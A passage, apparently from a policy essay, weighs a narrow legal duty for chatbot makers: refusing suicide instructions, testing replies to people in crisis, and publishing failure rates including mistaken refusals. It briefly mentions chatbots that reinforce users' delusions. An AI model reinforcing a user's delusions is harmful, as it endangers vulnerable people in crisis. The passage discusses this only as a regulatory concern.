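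A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. Legislators could require companies to refuse to give instructions for suicide, test their chatbots' replies to people in crisis, and publish the failure rates, including mistaken refusals. A company could show that it had complied, and a judge could review each requirement separately. But legislators can list only the failures they already know about, so a law written after the first suicide cases might have omitted chatbots that reinforce delusions.
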